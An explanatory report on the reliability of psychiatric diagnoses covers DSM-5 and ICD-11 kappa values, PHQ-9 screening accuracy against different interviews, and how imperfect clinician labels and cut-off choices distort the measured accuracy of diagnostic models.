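The researchers obtained usable kappas for 23 diagnoses, 15 in adults and 8 in children and adolescents. Where several centres tested the same diagnosis, the table shows the pooled kappa.

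| Diagnosis | Centres | κ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Adults** | | | |
| Major neurocognitive disorder (dementia) | 2 | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.88 |
| PTSD | 2 | 0.67 | 0.59 to 0.75 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 2 | 0.56 | 0.45 to 0.67 |
| Borderline personality disorder | 2 | 0.54 | 0.43 to 0.66 |
| Schizophrenia | 2 | 0.46 | 0.34 to 0.59 |
| Alcohol use disorder | 1 | 0.40 | 0.27 to 0.54 |
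| Major depressive disorder | 4 | 0.28 | 0.20 to 0.35 |
| Antisocial personality disorder | 1 | 0.21 | −0.02 to 0.47 |
| Generalized anxiety disorder | 1 | 0.20 | 0.02 to 0.36 |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder | 2 | −0.004 | −0.10 to 0.09 |
| **Children and adolescents** | | | |
| Autism spectrum disorder | 2 | 0.69 | 0.58 to 0.79 |
| Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder | 2 | 0.61 | 0.51 to 0.71 |
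| Major depressive disorder | 2 | 0.28 | 0.15 to 0.41 |
| Disruptive mood dysregulation disorder | 3 | 0.25 | 0.15 to 0.36 |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder | 2 | 0.05 | −0.08 to 0.17 |
| Nonsuicidal self-injury | 1 | −0.03 | −0.05 to −0.01 |

If clinicians diagnose major depression in 30% of a clinic's patients, a kappa of 0.28 means that a second clinician would confirm only half of the first one's diagnoses and would diagnose depression in 22% of the patients the first had not diagnosed with it. Agreement on PTSD was much higher. At the two centres that tested it, both of which included hospitals for military veterans, clinicians diagnosed PTSD in about 44% of patients. At that rate, a kappa of 0.67 means that a second clinician would confirm 82% of the first one's diagnoses and would diagnose PTSD in 15% of the other patients.

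The pooled figures average over large differences between centres. For bipolar I disorder, kappa was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio. The disorder was about equally common at both, so prevalence does not explain the gap. For mild neurocognitive disorder, a cognitive decline less severe than dementia, kappa was 0.76 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.18 at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). For adult depression, kappa ranged from 0.13 in San Antonio to 0.42 at UCLA.

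Disruptive mood dysregulation disorder, a new diagnosis for children with persistent irritability and frequent outbursts, had a kappa of 0.49 at a centre where most patients were in hospital. Kappa was only 0.06 and 0.11 at two centres with mainly outpatients. The researchers suggest that clinicians recognize the disorder more reliably when it is severe and when hospital staff can observe a child over time.

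Even with the special sampling, some disorders remained too rare to test properly. The researchers set aside any result whose confidence interval was wider than 0.5. One was a kappa of 0.77 for nonsuicidal self-injury (interval 0.25 to 0.99), measured at a different centre from the one in the table.

### Why agreement on depression was so low

The fifth edition kept the DSM-IV criteria for depression, so changes to the manual cannot explain the result for that disorder. For generalized anxiety disorder, the researchers applied both the old and the proposed criteria to the same patients and found similar kappa values. They concluded that the low values reflected how the trials measured agreement.

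They attribute much of the disagreement to patients having several disorders at once. In Houston, only a minority of the people with depression, PTSD, alcohol use disorder or generalized anxiety disorder had just one of the four. Suppose one clinician interviews a patient thoroughly and records all four diagnoses, while a colleague decides that PTSD accounts for every symptom. The two agree on PTSD but disagree on the other three. This pattern would fit the Houston results, where kappa was 0.69 for PTSD, 0.40 for alcohol use disorder and 0.25 for depression.

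If so, the clinicians may have noticed the same low mood and poor sleep and disagreed only about what to call them. An automated screening tool that flags depressive symptoms will likewise count as disagreeing with a clinician who attributes them to another disorder.

### The dispute over acceptable values

Before the results were known, Helena Kraemer and several colleagues wrote that a kappa above 0.8 would be "almost miraculous" and one between 0.6 and 0.8 would be a cause for celebration. They considered 0.4 to 0.6 a realistic goal and 0.2 to 0.4 acceptable.

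Kraemer's group argued that nobody should demand more agreement on psychiatric diagnoses than on other medical ones. When two doctors judge the same X-ray or similar material, kappa is most often between 0.4 and 0.6. The group found few studies in which two doctors had examined the same patient separately, and kappa in those was similar or lower. It was 0.36 to 0.60 for anemia judged from the lining of the eyelid, about 0.4 for skin and soft-tissue infections, and 0.07 to 0.26 for various findings from pelvic examinations.

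Spitzer and Williams objected, as did Jean Endicott, who had also worked on explicit criteria. Psychiatric researchers had traditionally used Fleiss's scale, which rates anything below 0.40 as poor. The DSM-III trial had reached 0.66 with separate interviews in ordinary practice, so they considered any result below 0.6 a cause for concern. They also noted that the researchers who had measured agreement on skin infections had called it poor, and argued that accepting such values in psychiatry would be a step backward.

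Kraemer's group replied that the DSM-III figure was probably inflated. The clinicians in that trial had picked their own patients, and the organizers had assumed, without checking, that the two diagnoses were independent. Only three categories seem to have had 25 or more cases, and their kappas were between 0.54 and 0.65. The group said it had meant that kappas between 0.2 and 0.4 might be acceptable for rare disorders, where a small amount of random error can hide a weak signal.

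The reply gives fair reason to doubt the 0.66, but it does not account for the lowest DSM-5 results for common disorders. At the centres that tested these diagnoses in adults, clinicians diagnosed major depression in 19% to 37% of patients and generalized anxiety disorder in 20%, so neither was rare. The comparison with other fields is also weaker than it looks, because a doctor who suspects anemia from a patient's eyelids can order a blood test, whereas a psychiatrist who suspects depression usually has no such test.

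In their final report, the DSM-5 researchers called kappa values from 0.20 to 0.39 "questionable", those from 0.40 to 0.59 "good" and those from 0.60 to 0.79 "very good". Agreement was good or very good on this scale for 14 of the 23 diagnoses, but it would have been satisfactory only for dementia by the standard Spitzer and Fleiss used in 1974. A reader who sees a model's agreement described as "good" therefore needs to know which scale the researchers used.

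### One interview or two

In *Method matters* (2015), Michael Chmielewski and colleagues tested how much study design affects agreement between clinicians, using the SCID to diagnose 339 psychiatric patients. Kappa averaged 0.80 across the diagnoses when a second clinician listened to a recording of the interview, but 0.47 when a second clinician conducted a new one. The criteria and interview schedule were the same, so the gap came mainly from having a separate conversation. The patients' answers to self-report questionnaires were highly stable between the two interviews, so their symptoms had probably not changed much.

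In Tehran, Shabani and colleagues found that SCID results agreed less when the interview was repeated than when it was shared, for every group of disorders they tested. The correlation fell from 0.95 to 0.40 for depression, from 0.99 to 0.51 for psychotic disorders, and from 0.95 to 0.77 for obsessive–compulsive disorder. Students' diagnoses of depression agreed better with psychiatrists' diagnoses (a kappa of 0.69) than with the results of the repeat interview.

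The drop is sometimes smaller. *Psychiatric comorbidities in hoarding disorder* summarizes other research on the same version of the SCID, in which agreement was only slightly lower with separate interviews than with joint ones. Kappa for major depression was still at least 0.75.

In the World Health Organization's trials of ICD-11, clinicians based their diagnoses on shared interviews. *The ICD-11 developmental field study of reliability of diagnoses* (Maj, Fiorillo and Luciano, 2018) reports kappas for adult patients in 13 countries, ranging from 0.45 for dysthymic disorder, a long-lasting form of depression, to 0.88 for social anxiety disorder. It describes the new guidelines as more reliable than the equivalent ones in the previous revision.

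These figures look far better than those for DSM-5, but they do not show that the ICD-11 criteria are clearer. *A critique of International Classification of Diseases 11th Revision criteria* notes that the two clinicians attended the same interview, so they heard identical answers. The observing clinician could also tell from the interviewer's follow-up questions which diagnosis the interviewer had in mind.

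Clinicians who share an interview do not always agree closely on the diagnosis. In *ICD-11 Guidelines for Mental and Behavioral Disorders of Children and Adolescents*, 25 psychiatrists worked in pairs to assess 52 young patients, with one asking the questions and the other observing. Kappa was 0.81 for disruptive behavior disorders but only 0.46 to 0.53 for mood disorders, anxiety disorders and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

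### Structured questions, training and the choice of patients

Agreement between separate interviews can be much higher than in the DSM-5 trials. *Reliability of DSM-IV Anxiety and Mood Disorders* (Brown, Di Nardo and colleagues, 2001) reports on 362 outpatients who each had two independent interviews, usually less than two weeks apart, at clinics in Albany and Boston that specialized in anxiety. Kappa was 0.59 for major depression, 0.65 for generalized anxiety disorder and 0.77 for social phobia, now called social anxiety disorder. Counting only each patient's most severe disorder raised the figure for major depression to 0.67.

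The interviewers were psychologists and doctoral students who all used the same semi-structured interview. Before joining the study, they had to match a senior colleague's diagnoses in three of five consecutive interviews without a procedural error. The researchers excluded people who were psychotic, in a suicidal crisis or recently misusing alcohol or drugs. Participants who took medication had to be on a stable dose, which made real change between the interviews less likely.

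Any of these features could have raised agreement, and the study cannot separate their effects. The interview schedule was probably not enough by itself, since Chmielewski's interviewers also followed one and their average kappa was only 0.47. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that reliability might be lower in clinics with a wider range of patients and less structured assessments.

The DIA-X-5, developed in Germany, is a fully structured, computer-assisted research interview that covers most common disorders. In *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders* (Hoyer, Voss and colleagues, 2020), trained interviewers used it twice with 60 volunteers, most of them students, on average nine days apart. Kappa was 0.77 for major depression, 0.71 for generalized anxiety disorder and 0.90 for PTSD.

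The sample was small, and only six people received a PTSD diagnosis in either interview. For major depression, the confidence interval ran from 0.60 to 0.95. The diagnoses also covered the volunteers' whole lives, so someone who recovered between the two interviews would still count as having had the disorder.

Agreement was lowest for social anxiety disorder. In a correction to the paper, Hoyer and colleagues give its kappa as 0.29, compared with 0.85 for having any disorder at all. Although the script made the questions uniform, one changed answer could reverse the diagnosis. The two interviews gave different results on social anxiety for 12 people, nine of whom had changed their answer on a single criterion. All 12 had said yes to the opening question about social fears both times.

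The same interview can also be more reliable in some countries than in others. *Validity and reliability of the Mini International Neuropsychiatric Interview in Sub-Saharan Africa* reports a test-retest kappa of 0.78 for psychosis across its whole sample, but reliability in individual countries ranged from good to poor.

### What clinicians disagree about

After each pair of interviews, Brown and colleagues' staff met to compare the two diagnoses, and a researcher recorded the main reason for any disagreement. For most disorders, the most common reason was that the patient had told the two interviewers different things, for example about how long a symptom had lasted. This accounted for 55% of the disagreements over generalized anxiety disorder and all of those over PTSD. Chmielewski's patients described themselves consistently on questionnaires, so the differences may have more to do with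 how people respond to a particular interviewer's questions than with how they feel.

When two interviewers disagreed about a phobia, they had usually heard about the same fear but differed on whether it caused enough distress or disruption to count as a disorder. Real changes in patients' symptoms between interviews mattered most for depression, which comes and goes, but explained only nine of the 53 disagreements about it.

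Interviewers also disagreed about which label to use. In 27 of the 53 disagreements over major depression, the other interviewer diagnosed dysthymia or an unspecified depressive disorder. These cases hardly matter for a screening tool, because both interviewers thought the patient was depressed. When Brown and colleagues combined major depression with dysthymia, kappa rose from 0.59 to 0.63.

Agreement on severity was even lower. Among 55 patients with major depression, kappa for whether it was mild, moderate or severe was only 0.36. When interviewers instead rated the severity of depression from 0 to 8, their ratings correlated at 0.65. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the numerical ratings also covered people with little or no depression, which raises a correlation. But using categories also reduces agreement, because interviewers who differ only slightly about a patient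 near a boundary can choose different categories.

Clinicians in routine practice also differ in interviewing skill, in how many of the criteria they cover, in how well they manage the available time, and in their access to information from other sources, according to Psychiatric Times' *Inter-Rater Reliability in Psychiatric Diagnosis*.

Written cases remove all of these differences, yet the doctors in Boberg and colleagues' survey often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is on the same scale as kappa, was 0.48. It was 0.50 among psychiatrists and 0.45 among trainees, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Doctors with 15 or more years of experience did not agree significantly more than beginners.

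Many of the doctors erred by focusing on a conspicuous symptom, such as an obsession, and giving too little weight to signs of psychosis, which take priority under the ICD's rules. The researchers had not told them to work through the criteria systematically, so the survey tested the doctors' usual judgment more than the criteria.

The result also depends on which cases the researchers wrote. Four of the nine described schizophrenia or the related schizotypal disorder, and these caused most of the disagreement. For the depression case, 88% of the doctors chose a depressive disorder, so two doctors picked at random would both have chosen one about 77% of the time. The same doctors would have had a higher alpha in a survey with more cases like that one.

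### How the human study sets the bar for a model

A model's developers can choose among these studies when they compare its agreement with that of human clinicians. Here are the kappas for two disorders:

| Human study | Design | Major depression | Social anxiety disorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSM-5 field trials | Separate interviews, usual methods | 0.28 | Not tested |
| Brown and colleagues | Separate semi-structured interviews | 0.59 | 0.77 |
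| Hoyer and colleagues | Separate fully structured interviews, lifetime diagnoses | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Maj and colleagues | One shared interview | – | 0.88 |

Suppose a model reads interview transcripts and reaches a kappa of 0.50 with a clinician's diagnosis of major depression. Its developers could say that it agrees with clinicians better than clinicians agreed with each other at any of the four adult centres in the DSM-5 trials. A critic could cite Brown's 0.59 or Hoyer's 0.77 and say that it falls short of human performance. For social anxiety disorder, the same kappa would be higher than that of the volunteers' repeat interviews in Germany but well below the other two results.

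A fair comparison uses a human study that matches the model's task. If the clinician diagnosed the patient from the same interview that the model read, the benchmark is Chmielewski's average kappa of 0.80 for shared recordings, and a model at 0.50 would be well below it. If the model interviewed the patient and a clinician held a separate interview days later, the benchmark is the average of 0.47 for separate interviews, and the same model would be slightly above it.

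Even a study with the right design may have involved different patients, and kappa also changes with how common the disorder is. Developers can have a second clinician assess some of the same patients under the same conditions as the model, instead of relying on a figure from another study.

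## How many cases do clinicians and questionnaires detect?

General practitioners who don't use a questionnaire recognize about half of their depressed patients. The PHQ-9 questionnaire flags 64% to 85% of people with major depression, depending on the type of interview used for the reference diagnosis. Both figures also vary with the patients studied and with what researchers count as detection.

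### Unaided recognition by general practitioners

Mitchell, Vaze and Rao (2009), in *Clinical diagnosis of depression in primary care*, pooled 41 studies of 50,371 patients that compared GPs' routine, unassisted diagnoses with a structured or semi-structured interview. GPs identified 47.3% of the patients with depression and recorded it in the notes of 33.6%. In the 19 studies that also reported how often GPs were right about patients without depression, sensitivity was 50.1% and specificity was 81.3%.

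The paper applies these rates to a practice where 21.9% of patients are depressed. For every 100 patients, the GPs would correctly diagnose about 10, miss about 10 and wrongly diagnose 15, so 42% of their depression diagnoses would be right. If 10% of patients were depressed, as in the PHQ-9 studies that Negeri and colleagues pooled, GPs with the same accuracy would correctly diagnose 5 of every 100 patients, miss 5 and wrongly diagnose 17.

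The 95% confidence interval for the pooled sensitivity is 41% to 59%, but results from individual studies vary far more. In a World Health Organization study, recognition rates ranged from 19% in Nagasaki to 74% in Santiago de Chile. Six Dutch studies reported figures from 26% to 79%. The lowest Dutch figure came from a study of older people and the highest from a sample of 99 adults, so differences in the doctors' skill may not explain the whole gap.

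Judging GPs on a single consultation may also underestimate their accuracy. Mitchell and colleagues found that GPs were more accurate in studies that followed patients for 3 to 12 months than in those that relied on one assessment or on case notes. A GP who suspects depression can ask the patient to come back before writing anything down.

Detection rates are much lower when researchers start from the whole community and search medical records. *Assessing and predicting adolescent and early adulthood common mental disorders* compared GP records in southwest England with a standardized interview of 3,084 people aged 17 or 18. The interview classified 243 of them as depressed, and the GP records identified between 3.7% and 24.3% of those, depending on how the researchers defined a recorded case. Many of the others may never have told a doctor how they felt, so these figures reflect whether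 people sought help and what doctors recorded, as well as whether doctors recognized depression.

The choice of reference can also make doctors look worse than they are. *Under detection of depression in primary care settings* reviewed 12 country-level reports from low- and middle-income countries. Primary care clinicians detected no depression in four of them and less than 12% in another five. Most of the reports used the PHQ-9 as the reference standard, and two of them counted a score of 5 as depression. Pooled detection in those two was 3.9%. But at a prevalence of 10%, Negeri's figures imply that fewer than a fifth of people who score 5 or more have major depression, so a doctor who diagnosed every case of major depression and nobody else would appear to detect only 19% of cases. The clinicians in the two reports still did much worse than that.

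### Ordinary diagnoses and standardized interviews

Clinicians outside general practice also show low agreement with standardized interviews. A 2009 meta-analysis by David Rettew and colleagues compared diagnoses from ordinary clinical evaluations with those from standardized interviews in 38 studies with nearly 16,000 patients. Clinicians and interviewers did not know each other's results. One of the researchers describes the findings in Psychiatric Times' *Diagnoses from Clinical Evaluations and Standardized Diagnostic Interviews Don't Agree*. The overall kappa was 0.27. Among individual disorders, agreement was lowest for generalized anxiety disorder (0.19) and highest for anorexia nervosa (0.86). The GPs' figures for depression give a kappa similar to the overall one, about 0.30 at a prevalence of 21.9%.

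The article suggests several reasons. Clinicians may give only one diagnosis when a patient meets the criteria for several, focus on the main complaint, take family history into account, or withhold a stigmatizing diagnosis. A standardized interview covers every disorder on its list and relies more on the patient's own view of whether a symptom is serious. Disagreement over a single criterion can also reverse a diagnosis, as it did for social anxiety in Hoyer's study.

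The interviews tended to produce more diagnoses than the clinicians did. Whether the extra diagnoses count as false alarms or as cases the clinicians missed depends on which method is used as the reference. The studies pooled in the meta-analysis disagreed about which was the gold standard, and Psychiatric Times reports that the meta-analysis could not determine which was correct.

Agreement is only somewhat better for more severe disorders. *Inter-Rater Reliability between Structured and Non-Structured Interviews* pooled 13 studies of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder and found a mean kappa of 0.41 between standardized and ordinary interviews. Results varied widely between studies, and the patients' age and sex and the type of clinic did not help explain why.

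In child psychiatry, *Diagnostic validity of the MINI-KID disorder classifications* compared a children's version of the MINI with diagnoses that experts made from all the information available over time. The study covered 101 patients at Swedish clinics. Overall agreement averaged 79.5% across seven diagnoses, mostly because the two methods agreed on which disorders the children did not have. Agreement averaged 92.7% on negative results and 35.4% on positive ones.

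### The PHQ-9 against three kinds of interview

Researchers have tested the PHQ-9 against interviews more thoroughly than almost any other psychiatric screening tool. *Accuracy of Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9) for screening to detect major depression* (Levis, Benedetti and Thombs, 2019) uses individual participant data from 58 studies. Negeri's group later extended the collection to 100 studies.

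Older meta-analyses had to rely on published summaries. One from 2015 combined all types of interview and estimated the PHQ-9's sensitivity at 78% for the usual cut-off of 10. In parts of its results, sensitivity rose with the cut-off, which cannot happen within one group of people because a higher cut-off never flags more of them. Levis and colleagues suspect that some researchers had published results only for the cut-offs at which the questionnaire did well.

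With the original data, every study contributes to the estimate for every cut-off, and each type of interview has its own estimate. The table gives sensitivity and specificity from Negeri and colleagues.

| PHQ-9 cut-off | Semi-structured interview | Fully structured interview | MINI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% / 53% | 91% / 61% | 96% / 60% |
| 8 | 92% / 74% | 77% / 81% | 85% / 80% |
| 10 | 85% / 85% | 64% / 88% | 74% / 89% |
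| 12 | 75% / 90% | 52% / 93% | 61% / 93% |
| 15 | 52% / 96% | 32% / 97% | 40% / 97% |

Sensitivity differs between semi-structured and fully structured interviews by 7 points at a cut-off of 5 and by about 20 points for most higher cut-offs.

Accuracy also depends on who takes part. In nine primary care studies with semi-structured interviews, Levis and colleagues found a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 88%. Still, only about half of the patients who screened positive had major depression, because just 12% of all the patients had it. Negeri and colleagues separately analyzed people who had no current psychiatric diagnosis or treatment, the only group that doctors would screen in practice. Specificity rose from 85% to 89% and sensitivity did not change. Specificity was also somewhat higher in men than in women, and in people aged 60 or over than in younger people.

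### Why the interviews classify different people as depressed

In *Probability of major depression diagnostic classification* (2018), Levis, Benedetti and colleagues tested whether the type of interview affects how likely people with similar symptoms are to be classified as having major depression. They analyzed 17,158 participants from 57 studies and controlled for PHQ-9 score, age, sex, clinical setting and the country's level of development.

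The MINI had the clearest effect. The odds of a major depression diagnosis were about twice as high with the MINI as with the Composite International Diagnostic Interview (CIDI), the most common fully structured interview. This fits the MINI's deliberately overinclusive design.

Excluding the MINI, fully structured and semi-structured interviews led to about the same number of diagnoses overall, but not in the same people. The next table applies the unadjusted diagnosis rates from the study to 1,000 people with the same distribution of PHQ-9 scores as the study's participants.

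| PHQ-9 score | People | Diagnosed in semi-structured interviews | Diagnosed in fully structured interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | 648 | 8 | 21 |
| 7–15 | 276 | 57 | 59 |
| 16–27 | 76 | 55 | 41 |
| Total | 1,000 | 120 | 121 |

The totals are nearly equal, but 17% of the fully structured diagnoses are in people who scored 6 or less on the PHQ-9, compared with 7% of the semi-structured ones. A cut-off of 10 misses all of these people, which lowers the questionnaire's sensitivity. After adjustment, the difference among low scorers just missed statistical significance. The opposite difference among high scorers was significant.

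An interviewer who reads from a script without asking follow-up questions may count poor sleep and tiredness from a physical illness as depression, or miss severe depression in someone who misunderstands a question.

This also explains why earlier comparisons gave mixed results. In five studies, the same people had both types of interview. In the three with at least 100 participants, fully structured interviews diagnosed major depression more than twice as often as the other type. But in a unit for people with alcohol problems, where symptoms are usually more severe, the two types diagnosed it about equally often. The difference is greatest where most people have few symptoms, as is usual in screening.

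Levis and colleagues measured severity with the PHQ-9, so their result shows that semi-structured diagnoses follow PHQ-9 scores more closely. It does not prove that semi-structured interviews are right. Interviewers also knew those scores in two studies and may have known them in 11 others that were unclear on this point, although adjusting for study quality hardly changed the results.

Researchers prefer semi-structured interviews mainly because they come closest to an expert's diagnosis. Yet in Rettew's meta-analysis, they agreed with ordinary clinical diagnoses no better than fully structured interviews did. There is stronger evidence that the two types of interview differ from each other. A MEMTAB conference abstract by Wu, Levis and colleagues reports that three meta-analyses of participant-level data found that the CIDI and the MINI tend to misclassify major depression compared with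 the SCID.

### What a different cut-off costs

In the earlier example of 1,000 people, 100 of whom have major depression, lowering the cut-off from 10 to 8 finds 7 more of those 100 but adds 99 false alarms, about 14 for each extra case. Raising it from 10 to 12 removes 45 false alarms but misses 10 more people with depression.

Researchers usually choose the cut-off with the highest Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. For the PHQ-9, this cut-off is 10 with semi-structured interviews but 8 with either of the other two types of interview. The index weights sensitivity and specificity equally. If 1,000 people are screened and the prevalence is 10%, one more percentage point of sensitivity means one more case detected, while one more point of specificity means nine fewer false alarms. Choosing the cut-off this way therefore treats one missed case as being as bad as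 nine false alarms, which may not be the right trade-off.

Negeri and colleagues see no clinical reason to pick a cut-off this way. They would prefer to weigh the benefits and harms that follow from each result, but there is little evidence for doing so. They knew of only one trial that had randomly assigned people to screening or no screening and had used the PHQ-9 or its eight-question version. Its participants had recently had a heart attack or a similar emergency. Only 7% screened positive, fewer than 40 people in each screened group, and the trial found no benefit. A US task force recommends screening adults for depression, while Canadian and British guidelines advise against routine screening, partly because of the false positives.

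Some patients whom a questionnaire wrongly flags are then wrongly diagnosed. *Improving the precision of depression diagnosis in general practice* reports a trial in which some GPs assessed patients as usual and others used a depression questionnaire to find cases. The MINI did not confirm the depression diagnoses given to 7% of patients in the usual-assessment group and 17% in the questionnaire group. Since the MINI tends to diagnose too many people, most patients with unconfirmed diagnoses probably did not have major depression.

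### Choosing the cut-off on the same data

A cut-off looks better than it is when researchers choose it and measure its accuracy in the same sample. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, measured the size of this effect as follows:

1. They treated the 44,503 participants in Negeri's data as a complete population. With all types of interview combined, the best cut-off was 8, with a sensitivity of 80.4% and a specificity of 82.0%.
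2. They drew 1,000 random samples of 100 people from this population, and then 1,000 samples each of 200, 500 and 1,000 people.
3. In each sample, they found the cut-off with the highest Youden index and calculated its accuracy in that sample.
4. They compared the results with the true figures for a cut-off of 8.

| People per sample | Range of chosen cut-offs | Samples that chose 8 | Average overestimate of sensitivity |
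|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 to 21 | 17% | 6.4 points |
| 1,000 | 5 to 11 | 33% | 1.8 points |

Estimates of sensitivity were 4.9 percentage points too high in samples of 200 people and 2.2 points too high in samples of 500. Average specificity stayed within one point of the true value throughout. The overestimate disappeared when the researchers fixed the cut-off at 8 in advance.

Sensitivity is affected more than specificity because it is estimated from fewer people. A sample of 100 contains about 10 people with major depression, and each of them changes the sensitivity estimate by 10 percentage points. Each of the other 90 changes the specificity estimate by about one. The cut-off that looks best is often one that a few of the people with depression happened to reach.

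Most studies are small enough for this to matter. Levis and colleagues cite a review of 172 studies of depression screening tools, in which the median sample was 194 people, with about 20 cases of depression. In 76% of the studies, the best cut-off differed from the standard one, and 40% of those recommended the new one. The PHQ-9's cut-off of 10 came from a study with only 41 cases, but it has since held up against semi-structured interviews in data with more than 1,500 cases.

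Language models and other automated screeners that produce a score or a probability also need a cut-off. Developers who choose the cut-off using the same patients on whom they report accuracy will overestimate sensitivity in the same way.

### What "as sensitive as a clinician" can mean

*A multimodal approach to depression diagnosis*, a 2025 paper on machine learning in primary care, argues that doctors need better tools because GPs correctly diagnose only 47.3% of cases. This sets unaided GPs as the standard for a new tool, and they are easy to outperform. GPs have a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of about 81%. At the cut-offs where the PHQ-9's specificity is closest to theirs, its sensitivity is 89% against semi-structured interviews, 85% against the MINI and 77% against fully structured interviews. This nine-question form therefore detects a larger share of cases than GPs do, whichever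 interview is the reference.

The comparison is not quite fair to the GPs, because the figures come from different studies. The PHQ-9 also covers the same symptoms as the interview and is usually completed within two weeks of it, whereas a GP may be seeing the patient about a knee problem. But any automated tool that analyzes a conversation about mood has the same advantage.

In other studies the clinician's diagnosis, such as one from a SCID interview, is the reference standard, so the clinician's sensitivity is 100% by definition and no screening tool can exceed it. But a second interviewer would sometimes disagree with the first. Levis and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.74 for major depression among 51 people who had two SCID interviews about nine days apart. If each interviewer diagnoses 15% of people, the prevalence in the SCID studies that Negeri's group pooled, the second would confirm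 78% of the first one's diagnoses and clear 96% of the people the first had cleared.

By that measure the PHQ-9 is more sensitive than a second clinician, at 85%. It also flags 15% of the people without major depression, while the second clinician would diagnose only 4% of them. Any screening tool can reach a clinician's sensitivity if its cut-off is low enough, so the claim means little unless the tool's developers also report specificity at that cut-off, for the same patients and against the same interview. If the tool is meant for general practice, they would also need to show that it does better than the PHQ-9, which most patients can fill in while they wait.

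## What would a perfect model score against imperfect human labels?

When researchers use clinicians' diagnoses as the reference standard, a model's score drops whenever it is right and the clinician is wrong. If the disorder is uncommon, even a perfect model could appear to miss half the cases. A less accurate model that repeated the clinicians' mistakes would score higher.

### Measured sensitivity and specificity

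Suppose 100 of 1,000 people are depressed, and a clinician has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The clinician correctly diagnoses 80 of the depressed people and wrongly diagnoses 90 of the other 900. A perfect model flags exactly the 100 depressed people.

| | Clinician: depressed | Clinician: not depressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: depressed | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Model: not depressed | 90 | 810 | 900 |
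| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Against this clinician, the model's measured sensitivity is 47% (80/170) and its measured specificity is 98% (810/830). The model would appear to miss 90 cases and raise 20 false alarms, although the clinician made all 110 errors.

The calculation works for any model. Let Seₘ and Spₘ be the model's true sensitivity and specificity, Seᵣ and Spᵣ those of the reference standard, and π the prevalence. We again assume that the model's errors are independent of the reference standard's.

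1. The reference standard says yes to a share q = πSeᵣ + (1 − π)(1 − Spᵣ) of the people.
2. Both say yes to a share πSeₘSeᵣ + (1 − π)(1 − Spₘ)(1 − Spᵣ). The first term is people with the disorder whom both detect, and the second is healthy people whom both wrongly flag.
3. Both say no to a share π(1 − Seₘ)(1 − Seᵣ) + (1 − π)SpₘSpᵣ.
4. Dividing step 2 by q, and step 3 by 1 − q, gives the scores that a study would report:

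measured sensitivity = [πSeₘSeᵣ + (1 − π)(1 − Spₘ)(1 − Spᵣ)] / q

measured specificity = [π(1 − Seₘ)(1 − Seᵣ) + (1 − π)SpₘSpᵣ] / (1 − q)

Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016) show in *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* that measured sensitivity is too low only because of the reference's false positives, and measured specificity is too low only because of the cases the reference misses. If the clinician in the example had caught all 100 cases but still made 90 false diagnoses, the perfect model's measured sensitivity would rise only to 53%. If the clinician had caught 80 cases and made no false diagnoses, the model's measured sensitivity would be 100%.

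Clinicians' false positives lower a perfect model's score more when the disorder is rare, because they then make up a larger share of the reference diagnoses. The next table keeps the clinicians' accuracy at 80% and 90% and changes only the prevalence.

| Prevalence | Perfect model's measured sensitivity | Perfect model's measured specificity | κ, perfect model and clinician | κ, two clinicians |
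|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 82% | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| 25% | 73% | 93% | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| 10% | 47% | 98% | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 30% | 99% | 0.39 | 0.20 |

Researchers often choose sensitivity and specificity because these measures do not depend on prevalence. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, points out that they can depend on it when the reference standard is imperfect.

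Ranking two models by measured sensitivity can even put them in the wrong order. At a prevalence of 10%, a model with a true sensitivity and specificity of 85% would have a measured sensitivity of 48%, just above the perfect model's 47%, because some of its false alarms coincide with the clinician's. Only its measured specificity, 83% compared with the perfect model's 98%, would show that it was worse.

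The formulas can also be applied to the PHQ-9, whose sensitivity is 85% against semi-structured interviews but 64% against fully structured ones. If its true sensitivity and specificity were both 85%, and the interviews' errors were independent of its own, a drop to 64% would mean that 30% of the fully structured diagnoses were false. Measured specificity should then have fallen slightly, but it rose from 85% to 88%, so independent errors in the interviews cannot explain the whole difference.

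### Correcting the scores

Researchers who know the accuracy of the reference standard can invert the formulas to estimate the model's true accuracy. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (Sherwin, 2022) gives an example with 110 patients, in which a test has a measured sensitivity of 76% and specificity of 80%. If the reference has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%, the test's corrected figures are 91% and 86%. If the reference's figures are instead 75% and 90%, the corrected ones are 85% and 100%.

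The 100% specificity is a warning sign because the exact result from Sherwin's formula is 101.5%, which is impossible. Chance can produce such a result in a small sample, but the assumed accuracy of the reference may also be wrong, or the errors may not be independent.

A real study of electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of the brain's electrical activity, shows how much the assumed accuracy of the reference matters. In *Assessing Diagnostic Tests*, Omurtag and Fenton (2012) compared two readings of EEGs from emergency patients in Brooklyn, one by a reference reader who knew the patient's medical details and one by the reader under test, who did not. With their correction, which also allows for disagreement between readers, the estimated specificity of the uninformed reading was 64% if the reference was perfect, but 81% if the reference had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%.

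Psychiatric diagnosis has no perfect standard for measuring clinicians' sensitivity and specificity, so researchers usually know only how often clinicians agree with each other.

### Is agreement between clinicians a ceiling?

Many researchers believe that a model cannot agree with people more than people agree with each other. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović, 2016) was that agreement between annotators, the people who label data, approximates an upper bound for a classifier's performance. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found the same idea in journal articles, university lectures and textbook slides.

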